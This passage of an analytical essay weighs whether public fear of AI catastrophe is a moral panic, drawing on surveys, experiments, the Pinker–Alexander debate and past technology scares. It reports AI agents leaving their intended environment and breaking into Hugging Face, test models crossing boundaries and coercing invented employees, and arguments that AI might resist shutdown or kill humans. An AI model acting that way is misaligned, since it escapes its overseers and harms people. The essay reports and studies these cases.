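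A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology. Thierer, who popularized the word, defines it more loosely as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. His definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so an intense response to a real disaster would qualify. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues acknowledge that calling a response a technopanic doesn't make the technology harmless.

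They also list signs of technopanic in writing about AI, such as quasi-religious language, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls with no mention of trade-offs. Their leading example is Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, which called for destroying rogue data centers by airstrike if necessary. These signs describe how someone argues and don't show whether the argument is correct.

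*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of fake news, lists the five criteria that the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed for a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. Going by the polls, fear of AI clearly meets the criterion of concern.

People who are hostile to AI disagree about who or what the enemy is. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) note in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, but that protesters' posters show anything from killer robots to surveillance cameras to figures on how much water chatbots use. People broadly agree that AI poses some kind of threat, but only about a quarter of Americans expect it to end humanity.

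Volatility means that a panic erupts suddenly and soon fades. Press attention to AI has followed this pattern, but the underlying concern has changed little in three years, which is long for a panic.

The remaining criterion, disproportion, matters most, and people can't check it without estimating the danger. It is easy to be careless about this. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 warning that a coming pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 began that same year and, by Lewis's own count, killed 7 million in three years. The pundit may have overestimated the death toll, but the danger was real.

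#### Hidden conflicts

Luccioni and LaCroix accept that there is a moral panic about AI, but they argue that it reverses the usual pattern. In a classic moral panic, the authorities stir up fear of a powerless group. In this one, they say, the people spreading fear include the heads of AI companies, and the public fears an imaginary, all-powerful version of the companies' own product. Their main complaint is that the catch-all term "AI" and the accompanying talk of extinction hide real conflicts over working conditions, electricity, water, personal data and who holds power. They say people end up debating whether a future machine might escape human control instead of who profits from today's systems.

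One of their examples is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the technology. This is a good point about blame, but people worried about misalignment have also been warning about agents that do things their makers didn't intend, so both the company and the technology could be at fault.

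The conflicts may not be hidden. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves say that data centers became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 elections, and that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have halted construction. These disputes and talk of extinction became more prominent in the same year. The catch-all term is probably more harmful than the extinction stories, because someone angry about an electricity bill, a lost job and a killer robot may struggle to say what they want changed.

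### The four main stories

Most fear of AI spreads through stories about who will do the harm. Four of these stories are especially common, and they tend to prompt quite different responses.

In the machine takeover story, people build a superintelligence and lose control of it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and so do Hinton and many employees of AI companies. Its long history in fiction helps it spread but also makes it easy to mock. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the physicist Max Tegmark on the serious version, in which the danger is a competent machine with goals misaligned with ours rather than an evil robot. The usual response is to call for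 a pause, a treaty or a ban, though some people conclude instead that the most careful company should build superintelligence first.

The story of mass unemployment depends only on existing technology getting cheaper. Workers tell it, and so do technology executives, who have an interest in persuading employers that their products can replace staff. Lewis replies that people have feared automation since the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and that it has always created more jobs than it destroyed. But that is little comfort to someone who loses a job and isn't suited to the new ones. People who believe the story may demand job protection, retraining or a share of the wealth, or refuse to use AI at work.

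In another story, a rival gets powerful AI first. American politicians and AI companies tell it about China. It is the only one of the four that gives people a reason to develop AI faster, and it can offset the caution that the takeover story encourages, even in someone who believes both. President Trump relied on it when he objected to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

The last story is about a secret plan. Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, discusses it in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories*. In one version, companies are building AI to wipe out jobs so that citizens will depend on government payments. In Trump's version, the warnings are the plot. He called talk of rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Dow thinks such theories appeal to people who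 want to make sense of uncertainty, feel in control and belong, and that AI stirs up all of these wishes. He adds that organizations really do conspire sometimes. Belief in a plot becomes a problem when people treat evidence against it as more proof. This story can lead people to distrust everyone, including anyone who might be able to reassure them or warn them accurately.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

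Critics often complain that the takeover story draws attention away from harm AI does now. In 2023 Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* singles out that editorial for a reply. Three days after Coxon resigned, Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that if we blindly believe people who say AI could kill us, we will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate.

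Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, had already tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the others each read five headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

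The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
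| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
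| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, ratings for it should have fallen, but most rose slightly. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A repeat of that drop would have been good evidence for distraction, but ratings rose slightly in the third, larger experiment.

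In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Either a ten-point scale can't capture the difference between a biased algorithm and the end of humanity, or people weren't taking the end of humanity literally.

Reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for weeks, as many Americans did in September 2026. The participants were also paid volunteers, and they answered before AI agents were in wide use. Most importantly, they could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals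 but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues examined some of that wider evidence and found that attention to immediate harms had not fallen, and in some cases had grown, alongside talk of existential risk.

Albergotti's claim is about people who believe the warnings blindly, a group Hoes and Gilardi didn't test. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 has little reason to care about unemployment in 2035. But few people are that certain, and worry about jobs rose between 2024 and 2026 while talk of extinction also grew. Merchant, a journalist who rejects the extinction story, thinks it may even help the movement against what technology companies are doing now. The evidence so far suggests that talk of extinction doesn't distract the general public from AI's other risks, but there is weaker evidence on whether it distracts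 journalists and legislators.

### Arguments about motive

Many people dismiss the takeover story because of who tells it. Ball argues that the AI industry imposed it on the public, and that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are too advanced for anyone else to understand. Luccioni and LaCroix call the alarm a form of marketing, since a product that could destroy civilization must be very powerful and therefore valuable. Messer (2026) writes more bluntly in *The death of humanity* that "[e]veryone selling you that story is selling you something."

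Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing".

The marketing theory explains companies' warnings about AI better than those of individuals. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up a well-paid job. They could still be seeking attention, but they aren't promoting the employers they left. Ball also thinks the technology giants now seem to believe their own myth. If so, they aren't simply making it up to sell chatbots.

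People who call the fear overblown face the opposite accusation, that they are serving the industry. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, called the worry a moral panic. Thierer and Barkley work for think tanks that generally favor light regulation of technology. Messer's promise of "the most magical age in human history" is also a sales pitch.

The accusation that AI companies spread fear as marketing is hard to reconcile with the accusation that people who calm the public are doing those companies a favor, because the first assumes that fear helps the companies and the second assumes that it hurts them. Both can be partly true, because the same warning may impress investors and make voters want restrictions, and a small company may lose from rules that a large one can afford. But anyone who makes both accusations should explain which companies gain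 from what.

People's motives for spreading or dismissing fear of AI don't settle whether the fear is justified, but they do affect how much weight to give their claims. This matters because outsiders can't inspect unreleased AI systems for themselves. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before hearing from the companies. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero. If the company is twice as likely to issue the warning when the danger is real, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. Likewise, reassurance from a think tank that would call the fear overblown whatever the facts were should leave the estimate unchanged.

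Newton grants that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them, but he still thinks their warnings deserve to be taken seriously. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which gives readers who judge arguments by motive a reason to dismiss his argument.

A better way to decide whom to trust is to look at who has been right before. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he used to side with the reasonable-sounding skeptics but changed his mind because they kept predicting that AI would stop improving, while the people who sounded crazy kept being right. That record is a reason to take the second group's other predictions seriously, but forecasting how fast AI will improve is different from forecasting that it will escape human control.

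## Whether the fear exceeds the danger

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe directly, so most arguments about whether the public is too afraid of one rely on what specialists think.

### What AI researchers estimate

The newest large survey of AI researchers came out in September 2026, with answers collected in 2024. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the 1,580 respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences and that most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs.

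A research group called AI Impacts runs the survey, and its *FAQ* lists earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they invited. They checked whether some groups were likelier to reply than others, but no such check can show how worried the other 85% were. Different respondents saw different versions of the extinction question:

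| What respondents judged (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that this happens within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The last row is strange because people who read the narrower question, about losing control of AI, gave a median twice as high as people who read the broader one. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be likelier than all the ways put together. Mentioning it probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

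In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording, so the "more than half" from 2024 could be a real increase or hardly any change. Alexander thinks today's researchers would give higher numbers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, though people can want a slowdown for other reasons.

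Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction at all makes it seem more likely. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* avoided this problem by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not the main answer. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% might still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

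Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when organizers of a Harvard event on AI and extinction put a version of the 2023 question to their audience. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about the risk than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in surveys of AI researchers too, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

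Pollsters usually ask the public to describe the risk in words rather than percentages, so the answers can only be loosely compared with researchers' estimates. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. If "likely" means more than an even chance, those people are far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher. But someone who told Politico's pollsters that there was a "moderate" chance may have meant something like 10%, which is an ordinary view among researchers. People who merely refuse to rule out extinction are therefore not much more pessimistic than most specialists.

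### Individual estimates

Estimates by well-known people vary much more than the survey medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists P(doom) figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Some of the gap arises because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or any existential catastrophe. The same person can also give different figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and elsewhere putting the existential threat at more than 50%.

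The estimate that drew the most attention in September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it, though Hubinger did label it as personal. Shendruk also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which would put the same risk into less than half the time.

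Time periods make a big difference. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. Klainerman (2026), in the skeptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which is about 33% a year. Both men work at leading AI companies and are very worried, but Williams's estimate for a world without a slowdown implies roughly thirty times as much danger in a given year.

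### The danger so far

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known case of AI agents going beyond what their developers intended. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the agents left the environment OpenAI meant them to stay in, and OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that no human directed the individual steps, and that an international scientific panel on AI devoted its first brief to the incident.

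*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes tests in which researchers invented the company, the employees and the chance to coerce them, but it also cites cases in which models crossed the boundaries of a test and affected real systems. Because of these cases, skeptics can no longer easily dismiss stories of misalignment as role-play or science fiction. The cases are still far from evidence that an AI system could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

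METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published the most useful outside judgment of present danger in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

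If people are safe because models have limited ability, they will become less safe as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. So METR and Hubinger could both be right, since METR was judging existing models and Hubinger was judging the next ten years. However, Semafor reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

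Models have been improving faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This makes it harder to argue that people fear AI because they believe the hype about it, since the public expected slower progress than happened. Anyone who thought the danger was small because AI would improve slowly should also now think it is larger.

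### The Pinker–Alexander exchange

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward zingers rather than truth, and instead set out four arguments in an open letter. Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker answered at length on 23 November. Their exchange is the fullest recent argument over whether fear of AI catastrophe is reasonable, and three of their disagreements matter most to that question.

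#### Whether intelligence can keep rising

Pinker thinks the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to superintelligence, until it reaches omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to observe and experiment, not just think, to learn about the world.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together in humans, rats, monkeys and AI. The models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He is hardest on Pinker's record. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures like GPT-3's inability to add one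 trophy to two. Since then, an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

Alexander has the better argument on whether AI will keep improving. His evidence for a general factor, a single quantity underlying AI's different abilities, is weaker, because later models had more data and computing power for nearly everything, and that alone could make their abilities rise together. But his argument doesn't need a general factor, because AI could be dangerous if it became better than people at enough things.

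Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A system that had to run slow laboratory trials couldn't invent a new weapon overnight, however clever it was. But he is arguing against omniscience, while Alexander claims only that AI will surpass humans. They needed to argue about how far AI would have to surpass humans before it could overpower them, and how much of that it could do by thinking, without experiments.

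#### Whether capable systems would want power

In 2022, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had missed the main argument, which is that some things are useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence). A system told to cure a disease could do so more easily with more money and computers, and couldn't do so if someone switched it off. It might therefore try to get resources and avoid shutdown even without any lust for power.

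Pinker's November essay opens with a scenario called "AI 2027", which Alexander helped to write. In it, an AI kills nearly everyone because humans have become "too much of an impediment" to its plans. An AI could have this motive without wanting to dominate anyone, though Pinker does not draw that lesson from the example.

The argument from usefulness also has a gap, because it applies to a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly over a long period, and today's models may not have goals like that. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a superintelligence very probably would have them, since companies want systems that can carry out long projects, and that they would very probably be the wrong goals. Pinker thinks competent engineers would notice and fix the problem. The July break-in suggests that engineers can't be relied on to anticipate everything, though it doesn't show that the agents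 were seeking power. Instrumental convergence answers Pinker's claim about lust, but it doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe is likely.

#### Whether a catastrophe deserves a number

Alexander has put the chance of extinction at around 25% to 30%. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Pinker also remarks, meaning it to sound absurd, that Alexander's estimate makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The two forecasts differ because people can check whether events that political forecasters give a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time, but can't do the same for extinction. There is therefore no way to learn whether a forecaster who says 25% for extinction is better than one who says 5%.

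Even so, people have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies a rough probability of disaster, even if they don't state it. Pinker's objection also relies on probabilities. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused worried people of adding "one dubious assumption after another". A long chain of assumptions is a reason for doubt, but how much doubt depends on how likely each step is. If a disaster needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a 33% chance. At 50% per step, it has a 3% chance.

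Pinker is right that a figure like 27% is falsely precise, and Alexander is right that refusing to estimate doesn't remove the need to choose. Giving a wide range would be more honest than giving a single number or no estimate.

Pinker also points out that "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was then only six weeks away. But the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. An uneventful 2027 would count against the scenario's timetable without showing that AI is safe.

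The two men may largely agree on what to do. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it. Their disagreement over probability matters for burdensome precautions but hardly at all for easy ones.

### Why specialists stay divided

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, who include many well-known AI researchers. They paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. Opponents disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts.

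LeCun and Yampolskiy are the clearest example. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree on what AI can do today. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep up, for instance with personal AI assistants that block manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require software that never fails, and that there is no second chance after an extinction. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of researchers, but Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also ended with little agreement.

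Different attitudes to speculation may explain some of the division. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a meeting in October 2026 where some participants discussed how to stop an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. The academics there were reluctant to speculate like that because their field had earned a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for AI collapsed. This caution may lower academics' estimates for reasons that have little to do with AI, just as a taste for speculation may raise other people's.

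### No agreed level of fear

A precaution that costs $10 and would prevent a tenth of a possible $1,000 loss is worth taking only if the chance of the disaster is above 10%. The 2023 survey can support either side, because the precaution would be an overreaction at the median answer to its main question, 5%, but worthwhile at the mean, 16.2%. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide, because it reflects how high the highest estimates are. But if very worried people were more likely to reply, the mean is too high.

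Nobody can show that the public as a whole is too afraid of AI catastrophe, or not afraid enough. But certainty that AI will kill everyone by 2030, or that it never could, is hard to defend, because nearly all specialists are less certain than that. Between those extremes, critics of the fear have a stronger case when they object to a particular law or the cancellation of a particular project than when they tell people to calm down.

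*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that not knowing how AI will develop is no reason to relax, and compares waiting for certainty to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. That is right, but uncertainty doesn't justify any precaution, whatever its drawbacks. Such uncertainty is also hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's own 99.9% estimate of the risk.

### Misdirected fear

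People can be too afraid of one harm and not afraid enough of another. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought that misinformation, authoritarian control of populations, and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. If they are right, someone who worries only about killer robots could have about the right amount of fear overall and still support the wrong laws. For example, rules against building superintelligence wouldn't stop a dictator from using today's AI to watch dissidents.

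People can also be wrong about the timing of a danger. Judging by METR's review, anyone who thinks the chatbot on their phone might kill them this year is too afraid. It would also be a mistake to conclude from that chatbot that future systems will be harmless, and the same person could easily make both mistakes. Pew asked Americans about job losses over twenty years, but most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AI that roughly matches human abilities within a few years. If they are right, a worker who plans to retrain in the 2030s may be right to worry about losing their job but start retraining too late.

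## What earlier fears of technology cost, and what they prevented

It is too early to compare fear of AI with how AI turns out, but that comparison is possible for several older technologies. In some cases, the response to a danger probably killed more people than the danger would have. In others, an alarm led to precautions that probably saved many lives.

### Flying after September 11

After terrorists hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while. Air travel was 20% lower that October than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tested whether some of these people drove instead and died on the road.

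He took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month, because 2001 had been running slightly above average before the attacks. In the twelve months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline predicted, which killed about 1,595 people, six times the 256 who died aboard the four planes. Driving also changed in the way his theory predicts. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips, had been growing by 1% a year but grew by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001. Both traffic and deaths returned to normal after about a year.

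Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe the main challenge to this estimate. A team led by J. C. Su pointed out that driving had grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1970, so the similar growth in late 2001 was not unusual. Su's team found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for driving drunk or on drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive less safely, rather than that people had driven more. Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with data from every state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27 miles, compared with a usual rise of 10, and deaths rose most where driving rose most, rather than closest to New York. This supports the view that people switched from planes to cars, though stress may have added to the deaths.

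The critique *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* objects that national totals still can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Some people may also have driven because new security checks made flying slower, which has little to do with fear. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and got a higher estimate than Gigerenzer, of 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all.

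It seems fair to call the switch from flying to driving an overreaction, even though nobody knew in October 2001 that there would be no more hijackings. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles was about as dangerous as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. If a shorter flight carried a similar risk, driving 600 miles was about fifty times as dangerous as flying. Terrorists would have had to make flying fifty times deadlier than usual before driving that distance became safer.

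Similar fears did less damage elsewhere. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found that Spaniards avoided trains but that there were no extra road deaths. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys and 10.6% more bicycle journeys than expected. In the second half of that year, London had 214 more cycling casualties than predicted, but no detectable increase in car casualties. The harm from avoiding something depends heavily on what people do instead, and few people who work in central London can easily drive there.

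### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave, and over the next fourteen months Japan shut down all its reactors. Both decisions seem to have led to deaths.

#### The evacuation

The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) gives the official count of "disaster-related deaths" in Fukushima Prefecture as 2,350 by the end of 2025, including 2,112 people aged 66 or over. The term covers people who died when their injuries got worse or when the strain of living as evacuees made them ill, so it includes some who were fleeing the tsunami, not radiation. But Miyagi and Iwate prefectures, where the tsunami killed far more people directly, had only 932 and 472 such deaths. The nuclear evacuation is the most likely reason for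 most of the difference. The count also depends on how officials certify these deaths, and Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) reports problems with that process.

Radiation seems to have done much less harm. The UN's scientific committee on radiation knew of no harm to residents' health directly attributable to it, and didn't expect a detectable rise in cancer (UN Information Service, 2021). CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, argues that the committee had too few measurements from the people who were probably most exposed, and points to 256 confirmed or suspected thyroid cancers among children in Fukushima's screening program. The committee thinks ultrasensitive screening found abnormalities that doctors would normally never have noticed.

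Evacuation is one reason radiation doses were low, so the low doses don't prove that evacuating was a mistake. A fair test requires an estimate of what would have happened if people had stayed. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, made this estimate for 191 residents of three nursing homes 20 to 30 kilometers from the plant. The homes were outside the compulsory zone, but everyone left within two weeks because they feared radiation and medicines were short. Murakami and colleagues used survival data from these homes and from homes in a nearby city that hadn't evacuated.

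| Scenario | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation, as happened (residents) | 11,000 |
| Staying, with a first-year radiation dose of 100 millisieverts (residents and 184 staff) | 5,800 |
| Staying, with a first-year dose of 20 millisieverts (residents and staff) | 1,100 |
| Radiation received while waiting three months for a prepared evacuation (residents and staff) | 27 |

The hurried move shortened residents' lives by an average of about 58 days. The two doses in the table are the top and bottom of the range that international guidelines set for emergencies. The last row suggests that the move itself did less harm than moving frail people before anyone was ready to care for them at their destination. But the staff couldn't know that the reactors would get no worse, and a home running out of medicine couldn't easily wait until June.

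There is a stronger case that the long-term relocation of about 160,000 people was an overreaction. *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents (2017)* compares the life expectancy a safety measure adds with what people would reasonably give up for it, and finds that the relocation wasn't worth it. The University of Bristol's *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time* estimates that staying would have shortened lives by about three months on average, less than the 4.5 months Londoners lose to air pollution. The same method does support relocating between 26% and 62% of the roughly 115,000 people who left the area around Chernobyl in 1986.

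#### The reactor shutdown

Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. Replacing it with fossil fuels raised electricity prices, and Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people then used less electricity and more died in very cold weather. The Cato Institute's summary of their work, published under the same title, counts 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. It argues that higher prices probably caused more deaths than that within four years, if the results hold for the whole country. This comparison is less certain than the figures suggest, because the official count of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima is nearly twice 1,232, although it includes some deaths unrelated to the reactors.

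The government also asked people to cut their electricity use by up to 15%, depending on the region and year. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) uses the differences in targets to estimate that the campaigns led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning on hot days. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

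Neidell and colleagues found no extra deaths in summer, whereas He and Tanaka did. Both may be right, because the two teams measured different things. He and Tanaka calculate that higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, and that public appeals and social pressure explain most of the rest. Adding the two estimates together may still count some deaths twice.

If the estimate of 7,710 deaths a year is right, the shutdown killed more people in one year than the evacuation has in fifteen. But fear was only part of the cause. The government first closed reactors in areas at high risk of earthquakes, which was reasonable in 2011, and closed the others as public concern grew. The government could also have told elderly people to keep their air conditioners on.

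### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how the closures changed electricity production. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimate that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. Policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures were worth it.

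Supporters of nuclear power often say that the phase-out kills 1,100 people a year. This number comes from a 2019 draft of the same paper, which put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, as the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported. The published range is lower, so 1,100 may be too high. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, gives a total of 24,000 premature deaths.

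The hardest part is deciding what Germany would have done without the Fukushima accident. emLab's *Out of phase* notes the country's long history of opposition to nuclear power. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives a few months before the accident. Fukushima may have brought forward many closures that would have happened anyway. The government could also have kept the reactors and closed coal plants first, so much of the harm came from the order in which it acted.

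### Golden Rice

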